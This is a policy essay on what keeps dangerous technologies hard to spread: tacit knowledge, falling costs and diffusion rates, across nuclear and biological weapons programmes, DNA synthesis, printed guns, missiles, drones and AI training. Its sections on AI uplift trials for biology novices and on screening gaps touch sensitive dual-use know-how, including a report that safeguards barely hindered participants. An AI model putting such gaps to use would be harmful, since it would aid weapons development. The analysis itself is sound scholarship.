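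MacKenzie and Spinardi set out limits to their claim. People cannot forget that the bomb works, and knowing this is enough to encourage a new attempt. The nuclear power industry preserves many related skills. A group that obtained stolen material might settle for a crude weapon, which could require less skill, although experts disagree about this. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore expected a long break to make rearmament slower and easier to detect, but still thought controls on nuclear material were essential. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) likewise treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one of several changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

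Stolen plans can slow a programme down. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* examines the network of A. Q. Khan, who stole centrifuge plans from a European company for Pakistan and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete and did not explain the designers' choices. Pakistan took about six years to develop its centrifuge, compared with an average of two years for countries that designed a simpler one themselves. Some of that gap must be due to the greater complexity of Pakistan's machine. North Korea did better because it chose a superior design and soon learned to make the parts itself.

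### Four biological weapons programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, disputes the common assumption that biological weapons are easier to make than nuclear ones because the organisms are cheap and occur in nature. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2014) compares large state programmes with small ones and finds that the results rarely matched the investment. The figures below are rough because all the programmes were secret. The Soviet staff and spending figures come from Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who moved to the United States in 1992.

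| Programme | Years | People | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1943–69 | About 3,900 at the wartime peak | About $700 million | Several finished weapons, never used; the president ended the programme |
| Soviet Union | Late 1920s to early 1990s | Up to 60,000 | Nearly $1 billion in 1990 alone | Very large production capacity, but a badly integrated programme |
| Iraq | 1974–78 and 1985–91 | A few hundred at most | Probably about $100 million | Crude bombs and missile warheads, never used |
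| Aum Shinrikyo | 1990–95 | A handful | Unknown, but the cult was rich | Several attempted attacks, with no known deaths |

Her chapter titles describe the American programme as "scientific progress, operational failure" and the Soviet one as "failed integration". She argues that success depended on how well an organisation let its scientists, engineers and production staff work together and learn from one another. Secrecy made this harder. The Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, so it divided the work among institutes that were allowed to know little about each other. When it moved production of one agent from Sverdlovsk to Kazakhstan in the early 1980s, it sent experienced staff as well as documents.

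Small programmes avoid the size and bureaucracy of large ones but still need skill. In an earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that the same factors constrained South Africa's programme and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, and that secrecy makes these constraints worse because members of a covert group cannot freely ask outsiders for help.

The comparison is good evidence that money and materials do not guarantee a weapon. It is weaker evidence about how much tacit knowledge contributed, because the failed programmes were also badly run. Aum's leaders, for example, expected quick results and gave important jobs to loyal followers. Yet Aum's chemists made nerve agents under the same leaders and the same secrecy, and the cult's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. Bad management therefore cannot be the whole reason for the biological failures.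 The cult's chemists may have been more capable than its biologists, which would also be a difference in skill.

"Never used" is also a poor measure of technical failure, since governments can have working weapons and choose not to use them. The Soviet Union spent far more than Iraq and achieved far more. Sixty years of effort overcame most of the technical obstacles, despite the waste.

Forecasters have often overlooked these difficulties. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, recalls that an American commission warned in 2008 of an attack, most likely biological, by 2013. No major biological attack happened. The need for tacit knowledge may be part of the reason, although few groups may have wanted to try. An anonymous reader's *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* accepts much of the historical argument but doubts Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's optimism that the barriers will remain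 as biotechnology advances. Past cases cannot settle that disagreement because the tools are changing.

### Why advanced weapons became harder to copy

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in the journal *International Security* in 2019 that the most advanced weapons now spread more slowly than they used to, although people often say that all technology spreads faster. They think a rising power in 1900 could generally benefit from copying what others had paid to invent, but that this advantage has mostly disappeared because weapons have become so much more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and has around 300,000 today, along with millions of lines of software. Small changes in one part can cause trouble in many others, and much of the knowledge of how to prevent this is spread across large teams that have built earlier aircraft.

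They compare Germany's effort to match a British battleship with China's effort to match an American stealth fighter. Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which made all other battleships obsolete, in 1906, and Germany had its own version in service three years later. The American F-22 entered service in 2005. China had access to stolen American data, foreign suppliers and a huge industrial base, but its nearest equivalent, the J-20, did not enter service until 2017, and at first flew without the engines its designers wanted.

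The gap between twelve years and three is large, but it comes from only two cases. Germany in 1906 was already one of the world's leading industrial countries, while China was still catching up in aircraft engines. China has since built hundreds of J-20s with its own engines, so complexity seems to have delayed imitation without preventing it. The argument also applies only to weapons that match the world's best. A country or armed group that settles for something simpler may not need most of this knowledge.

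### A delay that nobody can inspect

Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper", and the cases above support this. It added years to most programmes but seldom stopped a determined state with money and a scientific workforce. The delay can still be useful, because a programme that takes nine years instead of three gives other governments six more years to discover it, negotiate or impose sanctions.

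It is hard to estimate how much a lack of tacit knowledge delays a programme, because poor management has similar effects. A team that keeps losing staff, hides its failures from its superiors or cannot talk to neighbouring teams will learn slowly. Historians may attribute this to a lack of tacit knowledge or to incompetent leadership, and often both are true. Montgomery lists missing tacit knowledge alongside weak governance, low motivation and poor industrial capacity, and these reinforce one another. Iraq's nuclear programme bought advanced equipment abroad but lacked skilled people. It had also lost its main reactor to an Israeli air strike in 1981, which forced it to take a harder route.

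Skill is hard to regulate mainly because inspectors cannot measure what a team has learned the way they can weigh plutonium. Moodie, in the Arms Control Association review, observes that when the danger lies in what people know, policymakers have few tools, and those are weak. The most direct tool is to keep track of the people. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and other countries helped pay for civilian work for former weapons scientists, as Harris notes. This probably kept some of them from selling their skills, but it could not cover everyone. According to Dennis, Iran appears to have hired a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers.

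Outsiders also struggle to judge how much skill a rival has. Before 1991, intelligence agencies assumed that Iraq would start where other nuclear programmes had left off, and were surprised to find it using a method from the 1940s. The need for tacit knowledge can therefore protect the world for years without anyone knowing how well it does so or when it has stopped.

### Know-how inside AI companies

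Training a frontier model takes a good deal of tacit knowledge. Engineers have to choose and mix the data, keep tens of thousands of chips working together, and decide whether a strange result means the run is failing. In 2022 Meta published the logbook of a large training run, along with the model. The team restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months. Few companies publish such records now, and readers cannot learn from even a full logbook when to stop a run and when to wait.

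The best available measure of how much unwritten skill matters is how long competitors take to catch up. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google and Anthropic had models of similar ability about a year later. In September 2024, OpenAI showed a model that reasoned at length before answering, but did not explain how it had trained the model. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and published its method. Most of DeepSeek's researchers had trained in China, so the company seems to have had little direct contact with the people who developed OpenAI's model.

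Like the later bomb programmes, DeepSeek knew that the goal was achievable, but it caught up much faster. It did not have to build an industry first, and it could test an idea in days. It may also have learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models, as OpenAI alleged. The four months therefore reflect the combined effect of skill, published research, chips and possible copying, not tacit knowledge alone.

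Meta's experience, however, suggests that some important skills are not written down. It had more chips than almost any other company, but its main model of 2025 disappointed users. That summer it reportedly offered some researchers at other companies pay packages worth more than $100 million. A company would be unlikely to pay so much for knowledge it could get from papers, though bad management may also have been part of Meta's problem. Employees also take methods with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and xAI, which hired from several leading laboratories when it started in 2023, had a competitive model within two years.

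These cases suggest that know-how delays a well-funded company with chips and experienced researchers by months, or at most a year or two, which is much less than the delay in copying a stealth fighter. The delay could be longer for a newcomer with neither, but nobody has measured the effect of lacking know-how separately from the effect of lacking chips. The delay may also be growing as the leading companies publish less. It applies only to training a new model, since running a finished one from downloaded weights takes far less skill.

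### Whether AI can supply the missing skill

Novices can also learn from an AI model. If it can give them the advice an experienced colleague would have given, it could weaken the barrier that has made biological weapons so difficult for small groups. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts this, arguing that new tools, including AI, require new expertise to solve the problems they create (George Mason University, 2024). The history of the polymerase chain reaction suggests that her argument holds at first but less so later.

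Researchers have begun to test the question with trials in which some novices use AI and others use only the ordinary internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 access to the best models of mid-2025, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, everyone worked alone on five tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus, using a harmless one. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

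Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, and the AI group got further through most of the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from slight harm to a large benefit.

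The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some tasks, so it provides little evidence on whether a novice could set up and complete a whole project.

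Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because students normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the people without AI managed it. The groups with and without AI both rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Even before chatbots, videos could evidently convey some skills that text cannot, which complicates the usual account of tacit knowledge.

It is also unclear whether a lack of hands-on skill held the AI group back. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate answers to the same kinds of question. If wrong advice caused many of the failures, newer models might help novices more than the trial suggests, but only another laboratory trial could show this.

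AI helps much more when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The study was only partly randomised. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, while the other 47 worked under one condition. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, which suggests the novices did not know how to get the most from them.

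Smaller trials fit the same pattern. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory trials from 2025. One had eight participants and found no evidence of a benefit. The other had ten, and its results favoured AI, but it was too small to be conclusive. By contrast, a trial with Claude Opus 4 reported scores 2.53 times as high with the model as without it. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial of written planning. The trial involved no laboratory work and its result was not statistically significant, but the company says it has begun laboratory trials of more capable models.

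People with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. Hong and colleagues found no such difference, but nearly all their participants had very little experience, so they could hardly have detected one. This matters for security because far more people have a biology degree than have worked in a weapons programme.

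Current models still lack some of the judgement that MacKenzie and Spinardi's designers described. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics research and asked them what to do next. The best agents met about 41 percent of the criteria drawn from the laboratory's actual decisions. They interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which scientists similarly said that they use AI heavily but that it helps them less at the bench.

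In late 2026, AI gives novices a great deal of written knowledge but, as far as the trials can show, only modest help with practical work. The evidence on practical work is already out of date because it comes mainly from mid-2025 models. A company can try to stop its models from giving dangerous help, but 89.6 percent of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting such information despite the safeguards.

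## Falling costs and simpler ways to build

Some technologies have been too expensive for most people to build, even with the right skills. If a plant costs billions of dollars, a government only has to watch the few organisations that could pay for one. This stops working once the cost falls so far that people nobody is watching can afford one.

Suppose a capability costs *C* today, its cost halves every *h* months, and a group can spend *B*. After *t* months the cost is *C* × 2^(−*t*/*h*), which equals the group's budget when

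*t* = *h* log₂(*C*/*B*)

If *C* is $100 million and *B* is $100,000, the cost has to fall a thousandfold, which takes about ten halvings. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months. At that rate the wait is about 80 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated a sixfold fall each year, or a halving every 4.6 months, which shortens the wait to 46 months.

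The wait depends much more on the halving time than on the budget. Doubling a group's budget shortens the wait by only one halving time, whereas doubling the halving time doubles the whole wait. A government that has measured the halving time can therefore know roughly when to worry even if it misjudges its adversaries' budgets. The formula also assumes that the cost falls smoothly, but the history of uranium enrichment shows that this assumption can be badly wrong.

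### The gas centrifuge

Fissile material is the bottleneck in building a bomb, so the cost of enriching uranium largely determined who could try. During the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium at Oak Ridge by gaseous diffusion. By the 1960s, several countries were developing a much more economical method, the gas centrifuge. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, comparing the two methods. The table adds the Nuclear Museum's figures for Oak Ridge's cost and output.

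| | Diffusion plant at Oak Ridge | Small centrifuge plant |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 44 acres under one roof | Would fit in a school cafeteria |
| Staff | About 12,000 at the wartime peak | A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians |
| Cost | $512 million, or $6.5 billion in 2010 dollars | Perhaps $20 million in 2014 |
| Electricity | Nearly three times as much as Detroit | One diesel generator |
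| Output | With later extensions, most of the enriched uranium in the American Cold War arsenal | Enough for one bomb a year |

The saving per bomb was much smaller than the saving per plant (last row). But a government that wants its first bomb needs only a small plant, and diffusion did not work cheaply on a small scale. A 1960 study for the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a small centrifuge plant would need four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or thousands for a diffusion plant, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). *C* in the formula should therefore be the lowest cost of entry, not the average cost per unit.

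American officials saw the danger early. In 1954 the authorities in occupied West Germany, on Washington's instructions, blocked the sale of three centrifuges to Brazil. The 1960 study estimated that an industrial country such as Sweden could produce bomb material in about five years, and a less industrial one such as Brazil in six and a half. A 1964 revision raised these figures to eight and nine years for countries with no knowledge of American work. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes how the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands then agreed to keep new centrifuge research secret. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted this was possible but thought it "worth trying". By late 1966 only 495 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for diffusion. The secrecy lasted about 15 years, until A. Q. Khan's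 theft.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that theft was unnecessary because nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. He studied 21 national programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. The count differs slightly in Jenkins's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, where 13 of 20 acquired them without outside help.

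Kemp concluded that the technical barrier had disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, and that governments should concentrate on why states want the bomb. Kemp would still keep export controls because they make high-performance centrifuges harder to obtain and add to the difficulties of governments that run research badly, as Libya's did.

Few states built nuclear weapons after the cost fell, which suggests that cost was not the main thing holding them back. Since the late 1970s only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have joined the nuclear states, and only Pakistan used centrifuges to make its first bombs. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but built no weapons. Kemp told MIT News that most such countries seem satisfied with being able to build a weapon, and value their economic and security ties with countries that oppose proliferation. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the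 International Atomic Energy Agency, gives most of the credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By his count in 2014, only nine of its parties had ever been known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work. Where persuasion failed, some governments used sabotage or force, as when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025.

Montgomery goes further than Kemp's critics usually do and calls the spread of centrifuges a net success for nonproliferation. Khan's customers received poor designs, and intelligence agencies could trace their purchases. However, this evidence comes from countries that bought centrifuge technology, while Kemp's argument is about countries that made their own machines. Export controls can catch buyers but have little effect on countries that build their own. Kemp also considers secret centrifuge plants extremely hard to detect. Montgomery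 points out that analysts probably found North Korea's plant at Kangson from the heat it gave off, but we can't infer from one discovery how many plants they missed.

The attempt to deny states the means of enriching uranium therefore failed because of the centrifuge, but the wider attempt to keep the number of nuclear states small did not.

### DNA made to order

Instead of extracting a gene from an organism, biologists can now send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. Around 2000, a gene-length piece cost roughly $10 per base, or "letter" of the genetic code. By the late 2010s, the price was below ten cents. It had fallen a hundredfold in about 17 years, halving every two and a half years, which is far slower than in AI. It has fallen less since.

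Someone who cannot get a dangerous virus from a laboratory might try to build it from purchased DNA. Researchers made poliovirus from its published sequence in 2002. In the late 2010s, a Canadian team reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from purchased DNA costing about $100,000. Both teams were experts doing legal research, but their work showed that locking up samples was no longer enough to fully control access to viruses.

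The companies that make the DNA are a new chokepoint. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, compare orders with sequences from listed pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. Companies outside the group may do less. American guidance from 2010 recommended similar checks but didn't cover short pieces of DNA until it was revised in 2023.

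Most of this screening is voluntary. Laws in the United States and elsewhere restrict who may possess or export certain pathogens and some of their genetic material, but they generally do not require companies to screen every order. In the mid-2010s, the screening measures Harris listed were an industry commitment and the American guidelines. A 2024 American framework required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. That December the European Commission proposed compulsory screening. At the start of 2026, none of the United States, the European Union and Britain had a general law requiring it.

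Cheaper DNA makes voluntary screening harder to sustain. A specialist takes about as long to investigate a suspicious order when DNA costs ten cents a base as when it costs ten dollars, so the check makes up more of the price as DNA gets cheaper, and a company that skips it can undercut the others. Screening also misses orders it is meant to catch. In a test that MIT researchers made public in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The fragments were harmless by themselves, and the FBI had approved the test.

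Even so, nobody is publicly known to have carried out an attack with a virus made from synthetic DNA. Few people want to, and turning DNA into a working virus, and a virus into a weapon, takes laboratory skill that is not becoming easier to acquire as fast as synthetic DNA is becoming cheaper. The lack of attacks is weak evidence of how well screening works, because there may have been few attempts for it to stop.

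Benchtop synthesisers may matter more than the price of DNA, because they let a laboratory make DNA itself instead of ordering it from a supplier that could screen the order. Current models make mostly short pieces, and manufacturers can build screening into the machines. But a regulator would then have to oversee many machines instead of a limited number of companies.

### Additive manufacturing

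Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, builds an object in layers from a digital file. After an important patent expired in 2009, the price of a basic printer fell from more than $10,000 to less than $1,000 within a few years, and people began predicting that export controls would collapse. Montgomery cites a 2015 newspaper headline about home-made guns that continued, "Next it will be nuclear weapons. Really."

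Montgomery finds no evidence that 3D printing has made weapons of mass destruction more likely to spread. Large parts are hard to print, the process is slow, and printed parts still need skilled finishing by hand. Engineers also know less about how printed metal behaves than about how conventionally shaped metal does. Some of the necessary powders are already under export control, so ordering them can alert the authorities, just as ordering centrifuge parts did. The most advanced nuclear states are better placed than newcomers to benefit from the technology.

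Predictions about guns were more accurate, but early. In May 2013 an American group, Defense Distributed, published files for printing a plastic pistol. Two days later the State Department told it to take them down, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. The pistol fired one shot at a time and was liable to break, so the government's failure to recall the files had little immediate effect. By the early 2020s hobbyists had designed much better weapons for countries where people cannot buy gun parts, and rebels in Myanmar were using them. Cheap printers had been available for most of the intervening decade, so the improvement came from better designs.

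### A lower price or a way round the chokepoint

"Falling cost" can mean that a technology becomes cheaper or that building it no longer requires something it used to. When DNA became cheaper, customers still had to order it from a company, which could refuse at any price. The centrifuge let governments enrich uranium without the enormous plant that had made enrichment so expensive and visible. Later printed guns did not need the parts that gun laws restrict.

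A steady fall in price gives regulators some warning and leaves the supplier in place, so they can keep the existing control and extend it to more customers. A new way to build the technology can make that control obsolete within a few years, and past prices don't help predict it. Nobody could have forecast the centrifuge by extrapolating the cost of diffusion plants. Officials had several years' notice of it because they followed the research.

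The two changes are linked, because a low price brings in more people who might find a new way to build the technology. Cheap printers gave thousands of hobbyists the chance to improve gun designs. Three technologies are too few to establish a rule, but in each case the serious threat to control came from people avoiding the supplier, part or plant that authorities were watching, rather than from paying less for the same thing.

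### The cost of training and using AI

The most expensive AI models are still becoming more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, training costs multiply by 3.5 each year, and training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, multiplies by 5. Costs grow more slowly than compute mostly because chips deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year. If the trend continues, a single training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), and a cluster of 100,000 chips already costs $3 billion to $5 billion. There are exceptions to the rise, such as GPT-5, which used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Still, very few companies can afford to compete for the lead.

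Meanwhile, matching what an earlier model could do keeps getting cheaper. To measure this, Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and assumed that

capability = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is the training compute, *k* is how much a model gains from more of it, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated *k* from families of models that differ mainly in size, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

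The weak point is *k*, which comes from only three families, all made by Meta. One family implies a fourfold fall each year and another a twentyfold fall. With statistical error included, the range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

Other estimates vary just as widely. The eight-month figure from 2024 is based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The fastest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least compute anyone had used to reach each level of capability, using models from 2023 to 2025, and measured how quickly it fell. The median fall was 16-fold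 a year, and a subjective weighting of the levels gave 60-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed the evidence in February 2026 and gave a best guess of 10-fold a year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed capability | Halving time | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study | About 3 times | 8 months | 80 months |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | 4.6 months | 46 months |
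| MIRI, December 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 3 months | 20 to 30 months |
| Epoch AI, February 2026, best guess | 10 times (80 percent interval 2 to 50) | 3.6 months | 36 months |

The newer estimates show a faster fall, partly because they cover recent years and capture more of the training that follows a model's initial run. They are also noisier. A several-fold fall each year seems well supported, but the data do not justify choosing one row's estimate over the others.

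These figures may also overstate what a small group would gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured improvement may depend on using ever more compute. In one comparison described by Epoch AI, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in a very small run, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If that pattern holds, somebody with $100,000 benefits less from new methods than a company with $100 million. The experiments were tiny by current standards, though, so the pattern might not hold for large models. Much of the progress also seems to come from better data, including text that stronger models produced, so followers' costs may fall quickly partly because somebody else has paid for the leading model.

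The table counts only compute, but chips are getting cheaper too. If we combine the sixfold yearly fall in compute with Epoch AI's figure for chips, cost falls about ninefold a year. At that rate, the cost of a $100 million capability would fall to $100,000 in about 38 months, instead of 46 with the fall in compute alone.

The rising cost of leading models counteracts the fall in the cost of existing capabilities. If each year's best model costs 3.5 times as much to train as the last, its capabilities start from a higher price and take about seven months longer to come within a small budget. As long as both trends continue, governments would have more time with each new model, but still only a few years.

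Prices for using AI show the same split. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of running models on tests of science, mathematics and programming from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. Over the same period, the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because they were larger and reasoned for longer.

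Later data suggest a somewhat slower fall. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) studied an online marketplace for AI models up to October 2026 and found that the price for a given quality fell by about 70 percent a year, halving every seven months. The fall came from new models that offered more for the money, since sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model.

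Cheaper training matters for monitoring AI development because the same capability needs fewer chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates, using the slow 2024 rate, that a model requiring 10,000 advanced chips in 2022 would have required about 1,000 two years later. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that dangerous models could eventually be trained on small clusters that nobody monitors, and that controlling AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train them. Regulators would have to keep lowering any legal threshold based on compute to keep covering the same capabilities.

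AI has also seen the other kind of change, a way round the chokepoint. A group that downloads an open-weight model pays nothing for training, so the formula's long wait does not apply to any capability the model already has. Training costs can still keep a small group from getting capabilities that only closed models have, until someone releases an open model with the same capabilities.

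## How fast a technology spreads and how many hold it

Once a company releases a model's weights, anyone can get them the same day. When a control aims to stop a technology from spreading, fast spread means the control has failed, so it cannot also be used to predict that failure. Many writers nonetheless count this kind of fast spread among the properties that make a technology hard to govern.

A scorer can avoid this circularity by measuring how fast the technology spread before the control began, how fast it spread among users the control did not cover, or how many parties' consent the control needed at the start. These measures are all separate from the control's result, but none is perfect. For example, earlier restrictions may already have slowed the spread, and unrestricted users may have wanted the technology for different reasons.

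### How long technologies take to reach other countries

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Records rarely show when a country first used a technology, so they inferred the date from how use grew afterwards. Use climbs steeply at first and then levels off, so a country where use is still climbing steeply probably started later than one where it has nearly levelled off. The delay between invention and adoption was about four years shorter for a technology invented ten years later.

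In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended these estimates to 31 technologies and 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
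| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The table probably exaggerates how much faster technologies now spread. The data end in 2023, so they leave out countries that will adopt a recent technology after that. A 4G network also reuses the towers and customers of earlier networks. Solar power looks slow partly because the table counts from a laboratory cell in 1954, decades before panels were cheap enough for most countries to want them.

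Even so, the estimates support treating speed as partly a property of the technology. Taken alone, differences between technologies account for about 58 percent of the variation in adoption lags, and differences between countries account for about 28 percent. Countries also differ in how intensively they use a technology after adopting it. Fink and colleagues found that developing economies used technologies about half as intensively as rich ones, except for mobile networks.

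Armed forces face an extra obstacle because they often have to reorganise to use what they buy. Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that adopting a military innovation takes both money and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both, and few navies have ever run large ones. Suicide bombing costs very little, but armed groups had to change how they recruited and fought in order to use it. Many newer groups adopted it, while long-established ones such as the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and ETA in Spain did not. Even a cheap method can therefore spread slowly among organisations with settled habits.

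### Forecasts of nuclear spread

In March 1963, President Kennedy said he feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 unless efforts to stop the spread succeeded. There were six in 1970, counting Israel, and seven in 1975 if India counts as one after its 1974 test. A later forecast of 25 to 30 was even further from today's total of nine.

The pace of spread before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives a lower baseline than the forecasts. Between 1945 and 1970, five countries followed the United States in building nuclear weapons, or one every five years. At that pace there would now be about 17 nuclear states. The treaty and other controls appear to have prevented less spread when measured against this baseline than against the forecasts, but 17 is still nearly twice the real number. It is unclear whether the baseline is too low or too high. The United States had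 restricted nuclear information since 1946, so unrestricted spread might have been faster. But the early builders included the richest and most powerful countries, and the pace might have slowed anyway once they had the bomb.

The forecasters seem to have assumed that most countries able to build the bomb would do so. Montgomery separates gaining access to a technology from putting it into production, fitting it into existing systems, and keeping it despite opposition from other governments. A country can stop at any of these stages. Between 1958 and 2002, states or smugglers passed on sensitive nuclear technology at least 14 times, with limited success. Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany explored nuclear weapons but went no further. Brazil and Argentina started programmes but lacked a clear reason to finish them.

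Slow spread also gave governments time to respond. They tightened export controls after discovering Iraq's secret programme in 1991, and again after exposing the Khan network in the early 2000s. Montgomery expects this pattern to continue, with governments partly closing each new route to the bomb. To do that, they have to respond before many countries have used the route, so the useful measure of speed is how long a technology takes to spread compared with how long governments take to respond.

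### Missiles and armed drones

Seven governments formed the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The regime, which now has 35 members, is not a treaty and has no inspectors. Each member applies a common list of controlled items through its own export laws. The strictest rules cover any rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. A simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kilograms, and 300 kilometres is roughly the distance a state might need to reach a neighbour's cities. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all sales of these systems. They decide case by case on smaller systems and on many components.

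The regime seems to have slowed the spread of longer-range missiles. In the 1980s Argentina was developing the Condor II, a missile with a planned range of about 1,000 kilometres, with money from Egypt and Iraq and parts from European companies. Western governments began to block the parts, and the United States pressed Argentina to stop. Argentina cancelled the project in the early 1990s, but it was also short of money and had a new civilian government, so the regime was only part of the reason. About 30 states own ballistic missiles today, but only about a dozen own any with a range over 1,000 kilometres. Many of the others own versions of the Scud, a short-range missile that the Soviet Union was exporting before the regime existed.

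Suppliers outside the regime did the most to undermine it. North Korea sold missiles or missile technology to Iran, Pakistan, Syria and Libya. It had been copying Scuds since the early 1980s and had no reason to follow rules written by seven hostile governments.

Armed drones spread much faster than missiles, but not at first. Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann counted only three states with armed drones before 2011: the United States, Israel and Britain. By 2019, 21 states had acquired them. Later counts with a looser definition put the number close to 40 in the early 2020s.

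Governments restricted unarmed military drones less than armed ones. About 60 countries had some kind of military drone in 2010, and about 95 had one in 2019. Far fewer countries had armed drones in 2010, which suggests that restrictions on sales were limiting their spread, though arming a drone also takes suitable missiles and, for long distances, satellite links.

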